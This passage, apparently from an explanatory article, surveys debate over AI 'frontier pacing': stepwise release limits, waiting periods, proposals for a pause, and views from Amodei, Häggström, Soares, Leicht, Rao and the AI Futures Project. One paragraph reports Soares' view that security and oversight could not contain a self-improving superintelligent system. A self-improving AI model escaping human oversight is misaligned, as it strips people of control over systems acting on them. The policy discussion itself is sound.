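The safest response is to lift the limit gradually. If companies had to split the 15-month step into five 3-month steps and wait 3 months between models, the fifth model would come 12 months after the first. People could examine each model before the next one arrived. Governments could also limit chip purchases or algorithm research during the slowdown, so that fewer chips or algorithmic improvements accumulated.

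All of these require a government that can still enforce the rules when the slowdown ends. That is plausible if a domestic law ends as planned, but much less so if an international agreement collapses because one country has started racing. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as part of an international deal. The danger of accumulated chips is a stronger argument against a long ban with no plan for ending it than against Amodei's waiting period, under which companies would keep training new models.

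### Those who want a pause, and those who don't

Critics who think the level of AI is the main danger find pacing far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, pictures someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had compared the proposal in Amodei's first essay to slowing down to 50 km/h when the driver needed to stop, and he changed the 50 to 85 after the 14-day promise. Even if it took six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days.

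Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also criticized the employees' statement for understating the danger. He objected that its emphasis on security measures and oversight makes the problem sound manageable, but he thinks neither could contain a superintelligent system that is improving itself. Mowshowitz found this too harsh and thought fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded statement.

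The AI Futures Project has moved closer to supporting a pause. In early August, its members disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should begin immediately. By December, Lifland was recommending that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious. Under his plan, the United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

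Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He believes companies can build AI safely, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Leicht also thinks a pause would be a mistake, because developers might have to resume later in a worse position.

Others doubt that a limit is necessary. Leicht describes David Sacks, a technology investor, as skeptical of recursive self-improvement and in favor of putting more computing power into products. The AI Futures Project argues that such skeptics should readily accept a rule against using the newest models for research, because the rule will hardly slow anyone down if AI contributes little to AI research.

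According to Mowshowitz, some opponents consider any international preparation for pacing a step toward tyranny. But some enthusiasts for rapid progress support pacing. Rao (2026) uses the slogan "smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. Leicht similarly argues that a moderate speed limit could spare the industry a much harsher crackdown. He expects politicians to try to slow AI soon, perhaps after more incidents. He thinks they may shut down a company or two, or ban new models, if nobody has worked out a better method by then.
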